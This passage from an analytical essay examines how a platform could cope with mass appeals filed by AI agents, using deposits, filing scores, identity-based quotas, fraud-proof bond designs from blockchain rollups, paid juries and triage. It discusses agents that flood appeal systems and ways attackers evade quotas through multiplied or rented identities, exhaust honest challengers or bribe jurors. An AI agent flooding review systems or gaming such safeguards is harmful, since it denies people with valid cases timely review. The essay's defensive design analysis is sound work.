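It is unclear whether an agent would take a deposit into account. An agent trained only to win may treat paying it as a routine step in filing. The deposit can still deter hopeless appeals because the operator loses the money. If each of an operator's 50 agents files one hopeless appeal a day with a €25 deposit, the operator loses €1,250 a day and will probably change the agents' instructions.

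Deposits can also ruin an operator that has only made a mistake. If the platform did not recognise the faulty retry loop's 2,880 appeals as duplicates, €25 deposits would cost the operator €72,000. A prepaid account holding €500 would limit the loss by stopping the loop after 20 filings, or a little over three minutes, whether or not the agent considered the expense. But a well-founded appeal by another of the operator's agents would then have to wait until somebody added funds.

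The formula also shows when deposits stop working. Suppose an appellant gains *G* just from filing, for example because the penalty is suspended while the appeal is pending. The cut-off falls to

*p* > (*c* + *D* − *G*) / (*B* + *D*)

If the delay is worth €30 to the appellant, a €25 deposit and €1 of other costs will not deter the appeal, because it is profitable even if it is certain to fail. The platform has to either remove the gain from delay through its default rules or set deposits that exceed it.

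Two operators with the same chance of winning the same amount have the same cut-off, however rich they are, provided that both can raise the deposit. But rich operators often have more at stake, and they may appeal for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Filling the platform's capacity of 144 appeals a day with hopeless ones would cost an operator €3,600 a day in €25 deposits. A large company might consider this a reasonable price for delaying a competitor's appeal.

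Selling review in this way would do little harm if the money could immediately pay for more reviewers, but it rarely can because training them takes time. Fees may also bring in less than expected. The British tribunals expected to recover about a third of their costs but recovered less than a fifth. A platform that keeps forfeited deposits also profits whenever its reviewers reject an appeal, so it would be safer to pay the money into a fund that the platform does not control.

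A company might pay deposits for poorer appellants in return for a share of what they win. It would lose money on weak cases, so it would have a reason to turn them away. This would not help appellants whose cases are good but too small to interest the company.

### When the other side pays

A filing fee can encourage more filings if the other side has to pay it. In the United States, many companies require customers and workers to take disputes to private arbitration, and often agree to pay most of the fees so that claimants can afford it. This suited companies while few people filed, but law firms then began to file thousands of similar demands at once, a practice known as mass arbitration. A company can then owe large sums in fees before anyone has considered any of the claims.

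Suppose the company owes $1,500 for each demand. Five thousand demands would cost it $7.5 million in fees alone. The company would save money by settling for anything less than $1,500 per claimant, even if it were certain to win every case. In the filing model, the respondent's fee becomes part of the benefit of filing, and that part doesn't depend on *p*.

The fee puts the same pressure on the company whether or not the claims are good. Many claimants may have had good cases that were too small to pursue alone, and the companies chose individual arbitration, often to prevent customers from suing as a group.

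A platform would create the same opportunity if it billed the operator of a checking agent for every appeal against that agent's decisions. Two thousand appeals at €10 each would cost the operator €20,000, and the operator might withdraw valid penalties to avoid the bill. If the platform charged only for appeals that succeed, it would remove this pressure and still reward careful checks.

### Computation as payment

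Reviewers could also require appellants to spend computing time on each appeal. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that email senders solve a small computing puzzle for each message. This would take little computation for someone who sent a few messages, but a lot for someone who sent millions. The method, now known as proof of work, doesn't require a bank account, and the recipient can check the answer almost instantly.

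Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton criticised proof-of-work puzzles for email in 2004. In Naito's summary, a puzzle easy enough for legitimate senders takes almost no effort for an attacker with more computing power. Puzzles for agents' appeals would have the same weakness. If processor time costs six cents an hour, a ten-minute puzzle adds one cent to the cost of an appeal. To match a €10 deposit, the puzzle would have to occupy one processor for about a week. An operator with a thousand processors could finish it in ten minutes, while a small operator with one machine would miss its deadline.

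Proof of work also makes everyone pay, including appellants with good cases, because nobody can refund used electricity. A deposit is better on both counts if appellants can afford one.

### Charging for reviewers' time

A flat charge per appeal leaves a gap, since the 4,000-page appeal would cost no more to file than a one-page appeal. Naito proposes a score that estimates how much work each filing will take from features that a program can count, such as pages, references and items of evidence. For each feature, the program divides the filing's count by the median for past filings in the same field to get a ratio *x*. The score multiplies these ratios together, treating any ratio below 1 as 1:

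*S* = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

The weights *w* reflect how much each feature adds to reading time, which an institution can estimate from its own records. With all weights set to 1, a filing that is twice the median on three features scores 8. A filing that is ten times the median length but far below the median in references and exhibits scores 10. If ratios below 1 counted in full, the short lists of references and exhibits would lower that score to 0.4.

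The medians should come from a fixed period, preferably before generative AI became common. Otherwise they would rise as everyone's filings grew longer, and the score would not show the increase.

Patent offices already charge for some of these features. The European Patent Office charges for each claim beyond the fifteenth and each page beyond the thirty-fifth. A claim defines something the applicant wants to protect. A study of more than 200,000 European applications found that those with more claims took longer to examine, which gives some support for the fee on extra claims.

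After the office introduced its excess-claims fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research that Naito cites. Applications have grown longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but hardly at all for length. The 2008 fees clearly changed what applicants filed, but it is uncertain how much work they saved examiners, because applicants may have packed the same content into fewer claims.

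This is why Naito's score combines several features. A language model can easily shorten an appeal to avoid a page charge, but keeping pages, exhibits and references all low without losing anything is harder, though it may not stay hard for long. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed inputs, adding the score and a limit on submissions to hiring postpones overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. If applicants learn to evade the score within about six years, the combination does better than hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs. Naito accepts that they might learn within one or two years.

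### Making a person wait

Filings that score above a threshold, or exceed the submitter's allowance, would have to pass through a further gate in Naito's scheme. Naito sets four requirements for it:

- It must not judge the content of a filing, because software makes mistakes in doing so and people need time for it.
- It must not use more of reviewers' time as more filings pass through.
- The cost must be the time of a person whose identity somebody has verified, and not money.
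- Every filing must bear its own cost, so that no single payment or certificate clears a whole batch.

Ordinary fees per page or per claim meet all of these requirements except the one about a person's time. Naito excludes money because wealth differs enormously between submitters, so a fee large enough to matter to a rich submitter would shut out many others. Submitters differ much less in how much time they have.

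Naito describes a waiting office to show that something can meet all four. The submitter shows an identity document, waits, shows it again and receives a passcode for one filing. The wait is a base time, say two hours, multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold. Submitting 100,000 such filings would require 100,000 waits by real people, however quickly a model could write them.

If a typical appeal on the platform is five pages long, the 4,000-page appeal would score 800 on length alone. With a threshold of 4, its author would have to wait 400 hours. Naito would cap these waits, let people split them into sessions and exempt those who cannot manage them.

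A waiting requirement is more like a fee than it seems, because operators can pay other people to wait. Naito allows for this and treats the wait as a price. At €30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs an operator €60 per appeal, which the operator will pay if the appeal is worth more. In Naito's example, an applicant who expects €10,000 from a filing with a score of twice the threshold would give up only if the base time exceeded 166 hours. Waiting can therefore stop mass filing of nearly worthless appeals, but it has little effect on valuable ones.

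Waiting is also wasteful. If operators still filed all 2,000 appeals after the platform imposed a two-hour wait on each, people would spend 4,000 hours waiting to file appeals that take 333 hours to read. A €60 fee would have the same effect on an operator that hires people to wait, and would pay for six reviews. Unlike a fee, a wait allows people with no money to appeal, but it is harder for carers, people with disabilities and anyone who lives far from the office. Naito does not recommend the waiting office as it stands, and argues that any cheaper mechanism that meets the requirements should replace it.

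### Keeping poorer appellants in

Charges appeal to overloaded institutions because they are quick to introduce. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* finds that measures such as fees are the fastest response available to governments, but often make access less equal. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones.

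The British experience suggests that a platform should start with a small deposit rather than a high charge with exemptions for those who apply. The deposit would be proportional to the stakes, and the platform would return it to anyone who wins or whose losing appeal raised a reasonable argument. Reviewers would have to decide what counts as reasonable, but they would already have read the appeal. This rule also protects appellants who could not have known that they would lose.

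The platform could also waive the deposit on each operator's first appeal of the day. With 40 operators, this would allow at most 40 free appeals a day, which would take less than a third of the reviewers' time. Small operators would rarely pay anything, while an operator that filed 50 appeals in a day would pay deposits on 49 of them. But that operator could avoid all 49 deposits by registering as 50 operators.

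## Quotas, bonds and multiplied identities

The platform can waive the deposit on each operator's first appeal only if it knows which accounts belong to the same operator. Quotas depend even more on knowing this. Suppose each of the 40 operators may file three appeals a day. The platform then receives at most 120 a day, and its reviewers can decide 144. At that maximum, the simple queueing formula gives an average of 15 minutes from filing to decision. But if the platform doesn't check who is behind each account, an operator that opens 100 accounts may file 300 appeals a day, more than twice what the whole team can decide.

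A quota applies to everyone from the start, so a platform can impose one without first reading many bad appeals, whereas a court must read many bad filings before it issues an order against a vexatious filer. The quota fails when the platform miscounts the appellants.

### Who counts as one appellant

Running instances, meaning individual copies of an agent at work, are the easiest thing to count. *Deliberative Curation* does roughly this, since it identifies each agent by its API key, the code a program uses to log in. But an operator can start another copy within seconds, and the paper notes that agents, unlike people, lose little when an identity is banned. A limit of three appeals a day per instance would allow the platform's 2,000 agents 6,000 appeals a day.

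Counting by model has the opposite problem. If 30 of the 40 operators built their agents on the same commercial model, they would share three appeals a day, and one operator could use all three before the others filed any.

The operator is a better unit for quotas in most cases, because it bears the penalties and can change its agents' instructions, but it is the wrong unit when an agent acts for somebody else. If a company's chatbot files complaints for 10,000 customers, each customer may have a separate grievance, and a shared quota of three appeals a day would leave most of them without a remedy. It seems best to apply the quota to whoever bears the loss if the decision is wrong, which is the operator when an agent is fined and the applicant when a benefit is refused.

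*Deliberative Curation* also limits how many times each entry in the knowledge base can be disputed, regardless of who files the disputes. Once an entry reaches the limit, the software freezes it and refers it to an administrator. This stops an agent from using extra accounts to dispute the same entry forever, but an attacker can still use such accounts to reach the limit with weak disputes, so that the next person with a real objection has to wait for the administrator.

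The protocol also allows only agents with a good record to file disputes, so new accounts can't be used for flooding until they have earned that record. On the platform, a new agent could not contest a mistaken block under this rule. The simulation of the protocol never triggered the limit on disputes, so it provides no evidence of how well the limit works.

### Verified identities

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain extra votes or turns. J. R. Douceur described the problem in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. The obvious defence is to give each quota to a verified person or company instead of an account. An operator that wants a second quota then needs a second passport or registered company.

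*Accord* describes a check of this kind for jurors that would also work for appellants. A pool of jurors can require a credential from an approved issuer, such as a professional society or a service that confirms that someone is a real and unique person. The software checks the credential when a juror joins and again when it assigns a seat. Someone who wants ten seats needs ten credentials, and how hard those are to get depends on the issuer. An issuer can be careless and admit anybody, or biased and keep honest people out. That risk is tolerable when the credential only lets someone serve as a juror, but if people need a credential to appeal at all, the platform should accept credentials from several issuers.

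Identity checks can also deter people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as a worker complaining about a powerful operator. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce this problem by letting people prove, for instance, that an issuer has confirmed they are a unique person, without revealing the document behind that confirmation. To enforce a quota, the platform would still need a tag that stays the same each time a person appeals, which would let it link that person's appeals to one another but not to a name.

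No identity check prevents people from lending their identities. Suppose someone rents out a verified account for €20 a month. At three appeals on each of 20 working days, the operator gets 60 appeals for about 33 cents each. Even with verification, the operator can then get around the quota for a small fee. Lenders would charge more if they had to answer for false statements or wait in person for every filing, as in Naito's scheme. Companies are easier to multiply than people, so the platform would also need to find out who controls each one.

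### Large and small operators

Even with perfect identity checks, giving every operator the same quota is unfair to large ones. On a normal day, about one in 20 agents files an appeal, so an operator with 20 agents has about one appeal a day and an operator with 400 has about 20. If a fifth of those 20 are well founded, the large operator has four well-founded appeals but can file only three under a daily quota of three.

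A quota that rises with the number of agents fixes this but rewards operators for adding agents. A compromise between the two rewards splitting instead. Suppose an operator with *n* agents may file √*n* appeals a day. With 400 agents it may file 20. If it registers as *k* operators with *n*/*k* agents each, its total allowance becomes

*k* × √(*n*/*k*) = √(*kn*)

so 400 accounts with one agent each could file 400 appeals. Under any rule that gives large operators fewer appeals per agent than small ones, a large operator gains by pretending to be several small ones. Only a strictly proportional allowance removes that incentive. One appeal a day for every 20 agents would permit 100 in total, provided that the platform counted only agents that do real work and let small operators save up unused fractions.

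The platform could instead count only pending and lost appeals towards the quota. An operator could have three of these on any day, and each win would free a place for another appeal. If reviewers recognise 90 per cent of well-founded appeals, an operator with 1,000 of them could file about 30 a day before it had lost three. An operator with hopeless appeals would usually have to stop at three. The platform would give up its guarantee of at most 120 appeals a day, but the extra appeals would come mainly from operators it had wronged.

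### Bonds without identity

If verification is too costly or intrusive, the alternative is to let anyone file under any number of names but require them to put money at risk with each filing. Researchers have studied this approach most thoroughly in optimistic rollups, where software can flood a dispute system at machine speed and a successful attacker could steal large sums.

An optimistic rollup processes transactions on its own computers and posts the results to Ethereum, a public blockchain. A posted result counts as correct unless somebody challenges it within about a week. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held more than $30 billion in February 2025.

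The challenge procedure is called a fraud proof. Ethereum cannot afford to repeat the whole computation, so the parties first narrow their disagreement to a single step:

1. One party runs the computation and posts a claim about the result, along with a bond.
2. Anyone who gets a different result can post a rival claim and a bond.
3. The two parties compare their results at the halfway point. If they agree there, the error lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. They keep halving the disputed stretch until one step is left.
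4. A smart contract acts as referee. It checks that one step, and whoever got it wrong loses.

With this halving, or bisection, a computation of 67 million steps takes only 26 rounds, because 2²⁶ is about 67 million. Each side has a clock like those in chess and loses if its time runs out. The clocks allow about a week because an attacker may be able to keep an honest party's moves off the blockchain for a while. The referee always rules for an honest party that answers in time.

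### Delay or exhaustion

An honest party can easily win one such match, but an attacker can post hundreds of claims under different names. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) explains that running the matches one after another lets the attacker delay the result indefinitely, while running them all at once can leave the honest party without the money or computing power to continue.

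Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) calculate in *BoLD* how long an attacker could delay a dispute in Arbitrum's original system, where each party could fight only one match at a time. An attacker with *N* accounts posts a false claim from one of them and the true claim from the rest. The account with the false claim plays the attacker's other accounts first, and each of those loses on purpose, as slowly as possible. The dispute lasts about 2*N* challenge periods, or about 20 weeks with ten accounts and a one-week period. Arbitrum dealt with this by admitting only a fixed list of well-known parties, which is a strict form of identity check.

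If every match ran at once in the same system, *M* honest parties facing *N* attackers would have to play *M* × *N* matches. Ten honest parties and 1,000 false accounts would produce 10,000 matches. The honest parties would get their bonds back only if they could afford to keep playing until the end. Even then, they might not recover all their expenses, because each attacker's forfeited bond might have to be split among all of them. Donno (2024), in *Fraud proofs war*, calls this an exhaustion attack, in which the attacker tries to make the defenders run out of money first. In theory a rollup is safe if a single honest party is watching, but that party also needs enough money to see its matches through.

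Newer designs reduce the problem by having each party commit to the whole history of the computation, not just the final result. An accomplice who posts the true history can no longer lose on purpose by misrepresenting it later. Honest parties can therefore defend the same claim with a single bond, even if they do not know or trust one another.

### What an honest party must commit

Nehab and colleagues compare the funds an honest party needs to defeat a rich attacker under three designs. They say Optimism's design, which requires a bond for every move and runs all matches at once, requires the honest party to have at least 51 per cent of what the attacker is willing to lose. BoLD, which replaced Arbitrum's original system, requires 13.4 per cent. The requirement in Dave, their own design, grows only with the logarithm of the attacker's losses, so each doubling of those losses adds roughly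 the same small amount.

The 13.4 per cent figure for BoLD should be read as the honest party's share of both sides' money combined, because Nehab and colleagues also say that an attacker with 6.5 times the honest party's money would win (1 / 7.5). As a share of the attacker's money, it is about 15.4 per cent. If the figure for Optimism is also a share of the total, an honest party there would need slightly more money than the attacker (51 / 49, or 104 per cent). A blog post by the company Zealynx, which is not strong evidence, gives similar figures of about 15 per cent for BoLD and 109 per cent for Optimism.

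Arbitrum describes the ratio more favourably, saying it sized the bonds so that an attacker pays ten times the honest party's marginal costs. But proposing a result requires a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and fully resolving a dispute requires another 1,110. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, locking up 3,600 ether costs 180 ether a year. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD*, BoLD also guarantees a quick and correct result only if at least one honest party is "non-resource-exhausted".

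Dave keeps the cost down by limiting how many matches an honest party plays at once. With the recommended settings, the software puts claims in groups of four, and each claim is matched against the other three. A claim that fails to win its group gets a mark, and a claim with 21 marks is eliminated. The software then forms new groups from claims with similar numbers of marks, so the attacker cannot sacrifice some claims to keep others unmarked. Most false claims get a mark in every round, so the number of rounds grows slowly.

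Nehab and colleagues estimate what happens when an attacker spends three million ether. PRT is an earlier design from the same research group. The "single-level" versions settle a dispute in one pass instead of opening further disputes inside it.

| Design | Honest party's bond (ether) | Honest party's expenses (ether) | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| PRT, single-level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
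| BoLD, single-level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three-level | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

The 7 ether figure for Dave looks a little low, since the paper's count of 67 rounds implies about 10, but the difference hardly matters next to three million.

Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, answers for BoLD, which he helped to design. He objects to comparing Dave with the three-level version, because Dave relies on a newer kind of cryptographic proof that the single-level version also uses and the three-level version does without. He then works out the cost of single-level BoLD. Let *T* be the attacker's budget, *B* the bond and *P* the cost of defeating one false claim. The attacker can afford *T*/*B* claims, so the honest party needs

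*C* = (*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*

A larger bond reduces the number of false claims an attacker can afford, but it is more expensive to post. The total the honest party needs, *C*, is lowest when *B* = √(*TP*), which gives *C* = 2√(*TP*). With *T* at three million ether and *P* at 1.3, that is about 4,000 ether, or 0.13 per cent of the attacker's budget. This matches the total Nehab and colleagues give, so the two teams disagree more about which cost matters than about the numbers.

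Shoup thinks delay matters more than Nehab and colleagues allow. Even in a faster variant of Dave, a single false claim with a bond of 3 ether delays the result by an extra 1.75 days. He estimates that on an ordinary day this costs the rollup's users about 1.4 ether in lost interest, which the bond would cover. But delaying one withdrawal of 100,000 ether would cost its owner about 24 ether, and if everyone tried to withdraw at once in a panic, the cost could reach 200 ether. A bond large enough to cover the harm in a panic is far too expensive for a small honest party on an ordinary day.

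One way around this is to raise the bond as claims accumulate. In a scheme from the BoLD paper, the first claim requires a bond of *P*, the second 2*P*, and the *i*th *i* × *P*. An attacker who makes *N* claims must post about *N*²/2 × *P* in total, while an honest party who comes last posts about *N* × *P*. The scheme does not require identifying who is behind each claim or estimating the attacker's budget in advance.

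*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) keeps the honest party's starting capital constant by letting it reuse its winnings. It might play one match in the first round, two in the second and four in the third, paying for each round with the bonds it won in the previous one. Ten rounds are then enough to defeat 1,000 challengers. The design also limits how often anyone can start a new tournament, which keeps honest challengers from having to fight in many tournaments at once but slows everyone down.

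An attacker can also go after the honest party's moves by bribing the people who assemble blocks to leave them out. Berger and colleagues show that if a dispute lasts *T* blocks and the honest party must get *N* moves through, the attacker needs at least

(*T* − *N* + 1) / *N*

times the honest party's budget to be sure of winning. A week contains 50,400 blocks, and a BoLD dispute takes about 60 moves, so the ratio is about 839. The forum post *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* accordingly estimates that $12 million is enough to hold off an attacker with $10 billion. Long deadlines help the honest party here, because it needs to get through only occasionally while the attacker has to keep paying.

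Both camps have reasons to favour their own designs. Alvarez and colleagues work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, and Nehab and colleagues work for or with Cartesi, a competitor. The Cartesi team did concede in *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* that all three open designs available at the time, including its own, had weaknesses.

Shoup proposes that after about ten false claims, an honest party should stop playing matches and publish one cryptographic proof of the entire result. He estimates that this would cap the honest party's total cost at about 1.8 ether, however many claims the attacker posts. Coutinho and Teixeira (2025), in *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*, report that several projects, including Eclipse and MegaETH, have adopted designs that settle disputes with a single proof instead of bisection, but they doubt that these designs are as good as their promoters claim.

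### Whether anyone will challenge

These designs all assume that somebody honest is watching and willing to act, and *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the procedure depends on this. When nobody cheats, there are no forfeited bonds to collect, so watching costs money and earns nothing.

Lee (2025) argues in *Hollow Victory* that challenging a result may not pay even when the result is false. Suppose an attacker posts a false result and controls one of the accounts that can challenge it. When an honest party files a challenge, the attacker's second account files one too and tries to win first. If it succeeds and the winner receives a share *α* of the attacker's deposit *D*, the attacker loses only (1 − *α*) × *D*. A system that pays the whole deposit to the winner would let the attacker recover all of it. Lowering *α* prevents full recovery but also leaves less for honest challengers.

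Lee also considers an attacker who auctions off the right to win the dispute first. With *n* challengers whose valuations of the reward are spread evenly over a range *μ*, the winner of the auction keeps *μ*/(*n* + 1) on average. If *μ* is €100 and ten challengers bid, the winner keeps about €9 and the attacker takes most of the reward. Lee concludes that challengers will take part if their costs are below this amount, but that is too optimistic because each of them wins only one time in ten, so the expected gain from bidding is about 91 cents.

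The false result still fails in both cases, so the rollup's money is safe for now. But cheating could become cheap to attempt and challenging unprofitable, until nobody bothers to challenge false results. Lee suggests delaying rewards and having challengers first submit their evidence in sealed form so that others cannot copy it.

### What carries over to appeals

Fraud proofs work so well because all the rival claims answer the same question and at most one of them is right. A single proof can defeat a thousand false claims, and a tournament can set the claims against one another. But when 2,000 appeals challenge 2,000 separate decisions, any number of them may be justified, and rejecting one doesn't help a reviewer judge the next. The work of reviewing them therefore grows in proportion to their number, rather than to its logarithm or square root.

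The referee in a fraud proof also never makes a mistake. If an honest party had to win 20 matches in a row before a human referee who was right 90 per cent of the time, it would succeed only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). It would probably lose its bond, which would be safe in a rollup. Designs that require an honest party to win many times in a row are therefore unsuitable when people decide.

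Some appeals can be settled mechanically. Suppose an operator and a checking agent disagree about what the operator's agent did, and each has a log with a million entries. They could find the first entry on which the logs differ by halving the search range twenty times, and a reviewer would have to examine only that entry. This would not help in a case like the Brazilian trader's, where both sides agreed on what the compliance agent did and the fault was in its rule.

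Rising bonds can also carry over as rising deposits. If the platform charged 10 cents for the first appeal of the day, 20 for the second and so on, the last of 100 appeals on a normal day would require a €10 deposit. A flood of 2,000 would require deposits of about €200,000 in total, however many names the operator used. But someone with a good case who appealed at the end of that day would have to deposit €200 to contest a €100 penalty. The platform could let such people wait until the next morning without missing their deadline.

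Copying the rollups' numbers unchanged would be a mistake. Arbitrum warns operators of other chains that opening disputes to everyone invites spam and attacks by unknown parties. It endorses its open system only in the configuration it tested for its own main chain.

### When people judge

*Accord* applies bonds to questions that no program can settle, such as whether a freelancer delivered what a client ordered. In the paper's example, 2,000 USDC (a digital token worth about a dollar) is at stake, and the party that files pays 5 USDC for each of three jurors. The software draws the jurors at random, with better odds for those who have put up more collateral, and they vote in secret. Jurors who vote with the final ruling share the fees and the collateral that the others lose.

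The fees from a flood of disputes therefore fund its review. Two thousand disputes would bring in 30,000 USDC to pay for 6,000 juror seats, and the jurors keep their fees even if every case is frivolous. The juror pool can also grow faster than the platform's team of four, because anyone with the collateral and any required credential can join.

The software cannot check whether a ruling is right. It rewards jurors for agreeing with the final majority, and during a flood they may be able to do that without reading anything. Suppose a juror earns 5 USDC for agreeing and loses 50 for disagreeing, both within the range *Accord* suggests. If 20 per cent of appeals are well-founded and the other jurors judge them correctly, a juror who rejects everything unread loses 6 USDC per case on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50). If a flood cuts that share to 1 per cent, the same juror gains about 4.45 USDC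 per case. Once most jurors do this, well-founded appeals fail too, and nobody loses collateral for rejecting them.

Appeals to larger panels of up to 31 jurors are supposed to correct such mistakes. If jurors err independently and each is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right 57 per cent of the time with 3 jurors and 71 per cent with 31. If each is right less than half the time, larger panels do worse. Jurors who rely on the same language model to summarise the evidence will tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of 31 might be little more accurate than a much smaller one.

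Correction is also too expensive to be worth using against a €40 penalty. With a fee of 5 USDC per juror, an appellant has to put up 75 USDC for the first appeal, 155 for the second and 315 for the third. Slightly less than half of each sum is a bond that the appellant gets back when the dispute ends.

Multiplied identities also threaten the jury. Each account can hold only one seat on a panel, so a large investor has a reason to spread its collateral over many accounts. *Accord* calculates that someone with 40 per cent of the collateral would control a panel of three 35 per cent of the time, and a panel of 31 only 13 per cent of the time. With 60 per cent of the collateral, the chances rise to 65 and 87 per cent, so appealing to a larger panel makes things worse. Bribery may be cheaper. If the collateral in the example is also in USDC and a juror who votes against the final ruling loses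 200, bribing two of the first three jurors would cost about 410 USDC, against the 2,000 at stake. The attacker would then have to hope that the victim does not appeal, or pay the victim not to.

The evidence for the design consists of formulas and a simulation of how the software draws jurors. No human jurors took part. Kleros, the Ethereum court on which *Accord* is based, has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. The platform may well receive more than that on the day when all 2,000 of its agents appeal.

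## Triage: sorting, screening and grouping appeals

Even with bonds, quotas and juries, the platform may receive more appeals than people can read. Someone then has to decide which appeals reviewers read first, which they read briefly, which they group and decide as one, and which they never see.

| Operation | What it saves | Whom it can wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering by urgency | Harm from waiting, but no reviewer time | Appellants whose cases never count as urgent |
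| Screening out | All the reviewer time on rejected appeals | Appellants whose founded appeals the screen rejects |
| Short-form review | Most of the time on each appeal | Appellants whose point shows only in the full record |
| Grouping behind a test case | Nearly all the time on similar appeals | Appellants whose cases differ in a way nobody notices |

Ordering is the gentlest of these because it rejects nobody, but it doesn't reduce the number of appeals. If 2,000 appeals arrive every day and reviewers decide 144, most will never reach a reviewer, however they are ordered.

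### What a screen costs

Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 appeals are justified, and that screening software passes 90 per cent of the justified appeals and 10 per cent of the unjustified ones. Reviewers then receive 280 appeals, of which 90 are justified and 190 are not. The software rejects the other ten justified appeals before any person reads them.

The team can read only 144 of the 280 in a day. After a one-day flood this hardly matters, because the other 136 would take about three days to clear, compared with 42 working days for the backlog without a screen. If the flood repeats every day, the queue will grow unless the platform makes the screen stricter.

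The number of founded appeals that a stricter screen rejects depends on how well its scores separate them from unfounded ones. Suppose the scores of the two groups follow normal curves of equal width. Raising the cut-off until only 144 appeals pass would then let through about 77 founded appeals and 67 unfounded ones, so the screen would reject about 23 founded appeals instead of ten.

In a flood that lasts, the stricter screen is still better for appellants as a group:

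| How the platform chooses 144 appeals to read | Founded appeals among them |
|---|---|
| At random from all 2,000 | 7 |
| At random from the 280 that pass the looser screen | 46 |
| All those that pass the stricter screen | 77 |

Reviewers could instead read all 280 appeals that pass the looser screen, spending about five minutes on each. With the stricter screen, they have ten minutes per appeal and recognise 90 per cent of the founded ones they read, which leads to about 69 correct reversals. To match that at five minutes each, they would have to recognise 77 per cent of the 90 founded appeals that pass the looser screen.

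Screening does harm when reviewers have time to read every appeal. On a normal day, with 20 founded appeals among 100, the looser screen would reject two of the founded ones, although the team could have read all 100. The platform should therefore screen only while there are more appeals than reviewers can read.

### The Medicare backlog

Medicare's hearing level, where judges hear appeals about refused payments, fell years behind and then recovered. According to *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, appeals there rose from 41,733 in the 2010 fiscal year to 432,534 in 2014. This was a 936 per cent increase, while the hearings office's budget grew by 16 per cent. The law generally allows 90 days for a decision, but the average time rose from 94.9 days in 2009 to 877.2 in 2016, according to HHS statistics.

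Much of the surge came because Medicare had begun to use recovery auditors nationwide, which gave healthcare providers new decisions to appeal. These auditors are contractors who look for improper payments after Medicare has made them. Hearing-level appeals against their findings on hospital and other inpatient stays rose from 140 to 216,271 a year. Providers also became more likely to appeal. The share of refused inpatient claims that went to a first-level appeal rose from 2.5 per cent in 2011 to 5.2 per cent in 2013.

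A screen would have been dangerous here. In 2014 the judges fully reversed the earlier decision in 54 per cent of the appeals they decided on the merits. If the same share of that year's filings were well founded, a screen that wrongly rejected one in ten of those appeals would have turned away more than 23,000. However, reversals are an imperfect guide to which appeals were well founded. HHS attributed them partly to new evidence and to judges' freedom to depart from Medicare's guidance. An internal evaluation of 60 decisions involving this guidance found that judges had applied it differently from the level below in 30.

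The Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals tried several faster procedures, with little effect at first. By early 2016, settlement conferences had dealt with about 2,400 appeals, and senior attorneys who drafted decisions without a hearing had dealt with 671. The office's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2019 Congressional Justification* reports that each judge's team had doubled its output to about 1,000 appeals a year. The office warned that deciding more would leave too little time for reasoned decisions.

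Paying to settle cases worked better. GAO estimates that the hospital settlement described earlier, which paid 68 per cent of the disputed amount, removed 31 per cent of the appeals pending at the hearing level. New appeals also fell to 235,543 in 2015, after Medicare and Congress restricted the recovery auditors' reviews of short hospital stays.

The number of pending appeals fell from about 900,000 in late 2015 to fewer than 445,000 in the summer of 2018. At that point, HealthLeaders reported, the office was still planning to hire about 80 more judges, so the backlog had roughly halved before the main increase in capacity.

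In a lawsuit that the American Hospital Association (2018) had helped to bring, a federal court ordered HHS in November 2018 to clear the remaining appeals by the end of fiscal year 2022. According to the American Hospital Association (2022), Congress provided enough money for 170 judges' teams, up from 92. By March 2023 only 663 appeals were overdue.

In American Hospital Association and HHS's *Joint Status Report* (2023), HHS gave the credit to money from Congress and its own efforts, while the hospitals gave it to their lawsuit and the court's order. The fall in new appeals probably mattered at least as much. American Hospital Association figures show that recovery auditors' decisions led to only 97 new appeals in one quarter of 2019, and that new appeals of all kinds totaled 7,930 in the last quarter of the 2021 fiscal year, or about 32,000 a year at that rate. Even the original 92 teams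 could have decided almost three times that many, so the additional teams mainly helped to clear old cases sooner.

The average time to a decision kept rising until 2020, when it reached 1,430 days, although the backlog had been shrinking for years. The average covers cases closed during the year, so closing old cases raises it. It fell to 71 days in 2024. A platform that watched only this average might have abandoned the remedy while it was working.

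### Deciding similar appeals together

Medicare also made reviewers decide the same question repeatedly. A patient who rented oxygen equipment for a year generated 12 monthly claims. If a contractor refused the first claim, it refused the rest, and the supplier might have to file 12 appeals. Winning one appeal generally did not settle the others waiting at another level.

Grouping was an attractive remedy because a few appellants filed so many of the appeals. GAO later reported that in April 2017 Medicare told its equipment contractors to consider earlier appeal rulings on other claims in the same series, and to look for pending appeals they could resolve the same way.

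One contractor had already been applying the result of a successful first-level appeal to related appeals it was handling. Extending only favorable decisions is safe for appellants, because nobody loses a case without a chance to argue it. It is less safe for the payer, and HHS noted that somebody still had to check that each patient had received the equipment.

On the platform, grouping would help most with the faulty update that blocked 600 blameless agents. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on one appeal and one minute on each of the others to confirm that it had the same cause, the work would take about ten hours, instead of the 100 hours needed to spend ten minutes on every appeal.

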